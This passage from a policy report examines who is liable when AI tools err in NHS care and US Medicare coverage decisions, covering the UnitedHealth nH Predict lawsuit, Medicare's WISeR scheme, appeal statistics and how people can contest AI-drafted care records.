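Patients have a simpler route because an NHS trust has a non-delegable duty to them, meaning that it remains responsible for tasks it gives to someone else. Clyde & Co therefore think a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its AI tool was defective. After paying compensation, the trust can try to recover the money from the developer, ideally under a contract that promises repayment.

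NHS Resolution's *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* tells trusts that patients are far more likely to sue the trust than the software's maker. NHS Resolution runs the schemes that pay negligence claims against the NHS in England. These schemes still apply when a clinician uses an AI tool that her trust hasn't approved, as long as she is treating NHS patients as part of her job. An NHS doctor who takes the blame for an AI tool's mistake therefore risks her career and reputation more than her savings.

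Responsibility is harder to settle when the doctor behaved reasonably and the software was wrong. Clyde & Co expect the defendant to argue that the claim fails because there was no negligence, and that the patient has to pursue the developer instead. Mishcon de Reya read the taskforce as saying that a body with a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. These two positions could lead to opposite results for the same patient, and a court will have to choose between them.

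A patient must also show what would probably have happened with proper care. That could be difficult if the software has since changed and nobody can reproduce its output. NHS Resolution advises trusts to record which version of a tool they were using at any time, and clinicians to write down why they followed or overruled it. These records help a trust defend itself, but a patient can also use them to show that a doctor ignored two warnings.

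Clinicians could also be liable for not using a tool. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who decides, without a logical reason, not to use software that is good at finding tumours. A doctor may face criticism for trusting the software or for ignoring it. In either case, the court would ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported what she did and whether their reasons stand up to logical analysis.

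### What the National Commission heard and recommended

When Britain's National Commission asked for evidence, between 77% and 88% of respondents in each main group said the law on liability for healthcare AI was inadequate or had gaps. According to the MHRA, 75% of patients and members of the public called the law unfit for AI, compared with about half of health professionals. Most industry respondents (62%) thought existing laws work in most cases but leave some uncertainty, and another 14% were satisfied with them.

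Respondents agreed much less about the solution. Some would make the professional liable, others the hospital and others the manufacturer, and many wanted to divide liability according to who controlled what. Two cases the Commission had asked them to consider show why a single rule is difficult. If a doctor overrules a correct output, the manufacturer has supplied what it promised. If a doctor follows an incorrect output, both the doctor and the manufacturer have made a mistake, but the doctor might have had no way to know the output was wrong.

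Members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare agreed that unclear liability was a "significant blocker" to adoption, according to the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*. The commission's final report recommends a shared-responsibility model, in which manufacturers, providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. HTN reports that contracts would specify the risk controls each side must provide, so that frontline staff are not left with full responsibility for a tool after its release.

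Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, had warned in *“Widening gulf” between AI and the law* (2026) that clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for harm involving AI. It welcomed the Commission's recognition that doctors could become a "liability sink", the same problem as Elish's crumple zone. But its deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations on product liability law, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. Medical Protection has a financial interest in moving liability to manufacturers, but its complaint is fair because a contract between a hospital and a supplier gives a patient no new claim against either.

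The Commission recommended that the Department of Health and Social Care bring organisations together to ensure that patients have access to redress. Patients gain nothing from this recommendation until someone turns it into a procedure.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Compensation comes late, if at all, but an appeal can sometimes change a decision while it still matters. Appeals also provide oversight, because the person affected often knows something that the software and its reviewers missed. The best figures on appeals come from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people. Many people on Medicare choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover and decide what to pay for.

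One of those insurers, UnitedHealth, is defending a lawsuit over nH Predict, which compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long she will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two dead members sued in November 2023. Their complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used the estimates to override doctors and cut off payment for nursing care, and that managers pressed staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. One of the two members, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family says it paid about $150,000 for his care after the insurer stopped paying. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide.

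The complaint also alleges an error rate of more than 90%, which journalists have often repeated. This figure refers to the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of members appeal, so even if both figures are correct, they provide very little information about the other 99.8%.

The court has made no finding on whether the tool wrongly denied anyone care. It dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the contract claims to continue (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). Those claims rest on plan documents that said clinicians would make coverage decisions, according to *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026). The plaintiffs could therefore win by proving that software made the decisions, without proving how accurate it was.

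In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories (Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) still called the case a "putative" class action, meaning that the court had not yet allowed the families to sue on behalf of other members. By August the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). After almost three years, the families had won little more than access to evidence, which is too slow to help someone who needs a nursing home bed this week.

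### Medicare's own experiment

In January 2026 Medicare began using AI to help review some requests in its traditional programme, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. The WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and Medicare plans to run it for six years. It applies to a short list of treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis.

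A doctor can ask for approval before treatment, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Private companies use software to assess the requests. The software may help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. California has a similar rule for private insurers.

The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse to approve treatment, adjusted for the quality of their work. A clinician who reviews refusals for one of these companies therefore works for an employer that earns more when she upholds them. She may resist that pressure, but the payment scheme weakens the human review requirement, which was supposed to protect patients from wrongful refusals.

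A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes, but she can't formally appeal until she has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay for it. A hospital may be unwilling to operate at the risk of not being paid. A patient who then gives up doesn't appear in the appeal figures, so a low number of appeals would be poor evidence that the reviewers were right. Medicare would need to follow the patients whose requests were refused and find out how many went without treatment they needed.

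### How few people appeal

KFF, an American health policy organisation, counted about 3.2 million refusals of advance approval by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023. People appealed 11.7% of them, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved.

The 82% figure can't be applied to all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. A better guide is a random sample of refusals from one week in June 2019, reviewed by the inspector general of the US health department. The review, published in 2022, found that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval had met Medicare's rules.

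If that 13% also applied in 2023, insurers wrongly refused about 416,000 requests. Appeals reversed about 306,000 refusals, so even if every one of those had been wrong, about 110,000 wrong refusals would have remained. The true number is probably higher, since some of the reversals depended on new documents. (The two sources cover different years and define a wrong refusal differently, so this is only a rough estimate.)

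Appeals are useful as warnings, but they are a poor measure of accuracy. An insurer that loses four appeals in five should investigate its refusals, but one that receives no appeals can't assume that its decisions are good. Councils could learn from the complaints they receive by recording whether AI contributed to each disputed decision.

### What a person needs to contest an output

The mother whose words the software reversed can't object to the sentence until she knows it exists. She also needs to know that software drafted it, because a dropped "never" is a more obvious error to look for in a machine's note than in one written by a person who was listening. CASCAIDr reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants AI-generated care records to carry a clear label. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, told Healthcare Management that patients want to know when clinicians use AI.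 A line on the record itself would be far more useful to someone disputing it than a poster in the waiting room.

A person appealing a decision also needs reasons that she can answer. She has nothing to dispute if she is told "the assessment found insufficient need", but if she is told "you told us that you can wash without help", she can explain that she was describing her good days.

In the UK she can ask for a copy of her record, and the council normally has a month to provide it, or up to three for a complex request. It can withhold some social work information if disclosing it would be likely to cause someone serious harm. The final note may not be enough to prove her point. If the council has deleted the recording and the transcript, she will have only her memory to dispute a note the social worker signed.

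She can then ask the council to correct inaccurate facts, and the council must normally tell anyone who received the wrong version, such as a school or the police. It doesn't have to delete a professional's opinion because she disagrees with it, though she can ask it to add her own account. AI summaries make it harder to tell what is a professional's opinion. "She minimises her brother's drinking" looks like a professional judgement, but it may be wording that the software generated and the social worker never considered. If someone disputes such a sentence, the council should ask the worker whether she holds that opinion and why. If the worker can't say, the council shouldn't keep the sentence in the file as her opinion.

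An appeal needs a reviewer who didn't make the first decision and has the power to change it. When a Medicare Advantage plan reconsiders a refusal made on medical grounds, it must use a different doctor, and if it still refuses, it must send the case to an outside reviewer. Appeal rights are weaker in adult social care in England. The Care Act 2014 gave ministers the power to create an appeals system, but they haven't done so. A person who disagrees with an assessment therefore complains to the council and then to an ombudsman, who mostly examines whether the council followed a proper process.

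The new reviewer should start from the recording, the original letters or a conversation with the person, and leave the AI's summary until last.

### People who can't use these rights

Appealing takes time, confidence and usually some help. A man with dementia may not remember what he told the assessor. A patient recovering from a broken hip may have to leave the nursing home before her appeal is heard. Parents under investigation may fear that challenging a record will make them look uncooperative.

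Some of these people are also more likely to have mistakes in their records. CASCAIDr notes that transcription errors are a particular problem with accents and dialects. Someone who speaks English as a second language may therefore get a less accurate note and find it harder to read, especially since the software tends to use more formal and clinical language than social workers are supposed to.

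English law requires councils to arrange an independent advocate for adults who would have substantial difficulty taking part in a care assessment and have no suitable friend or relative to help. Councils could ask these advocates to go through the AI's summary with the person while they still remember the conversation well. Each month, councils could also take a random sample of decisions to refuse or reduce care and send someone independent to ask each person affected what happened, without waiting for a complaint.
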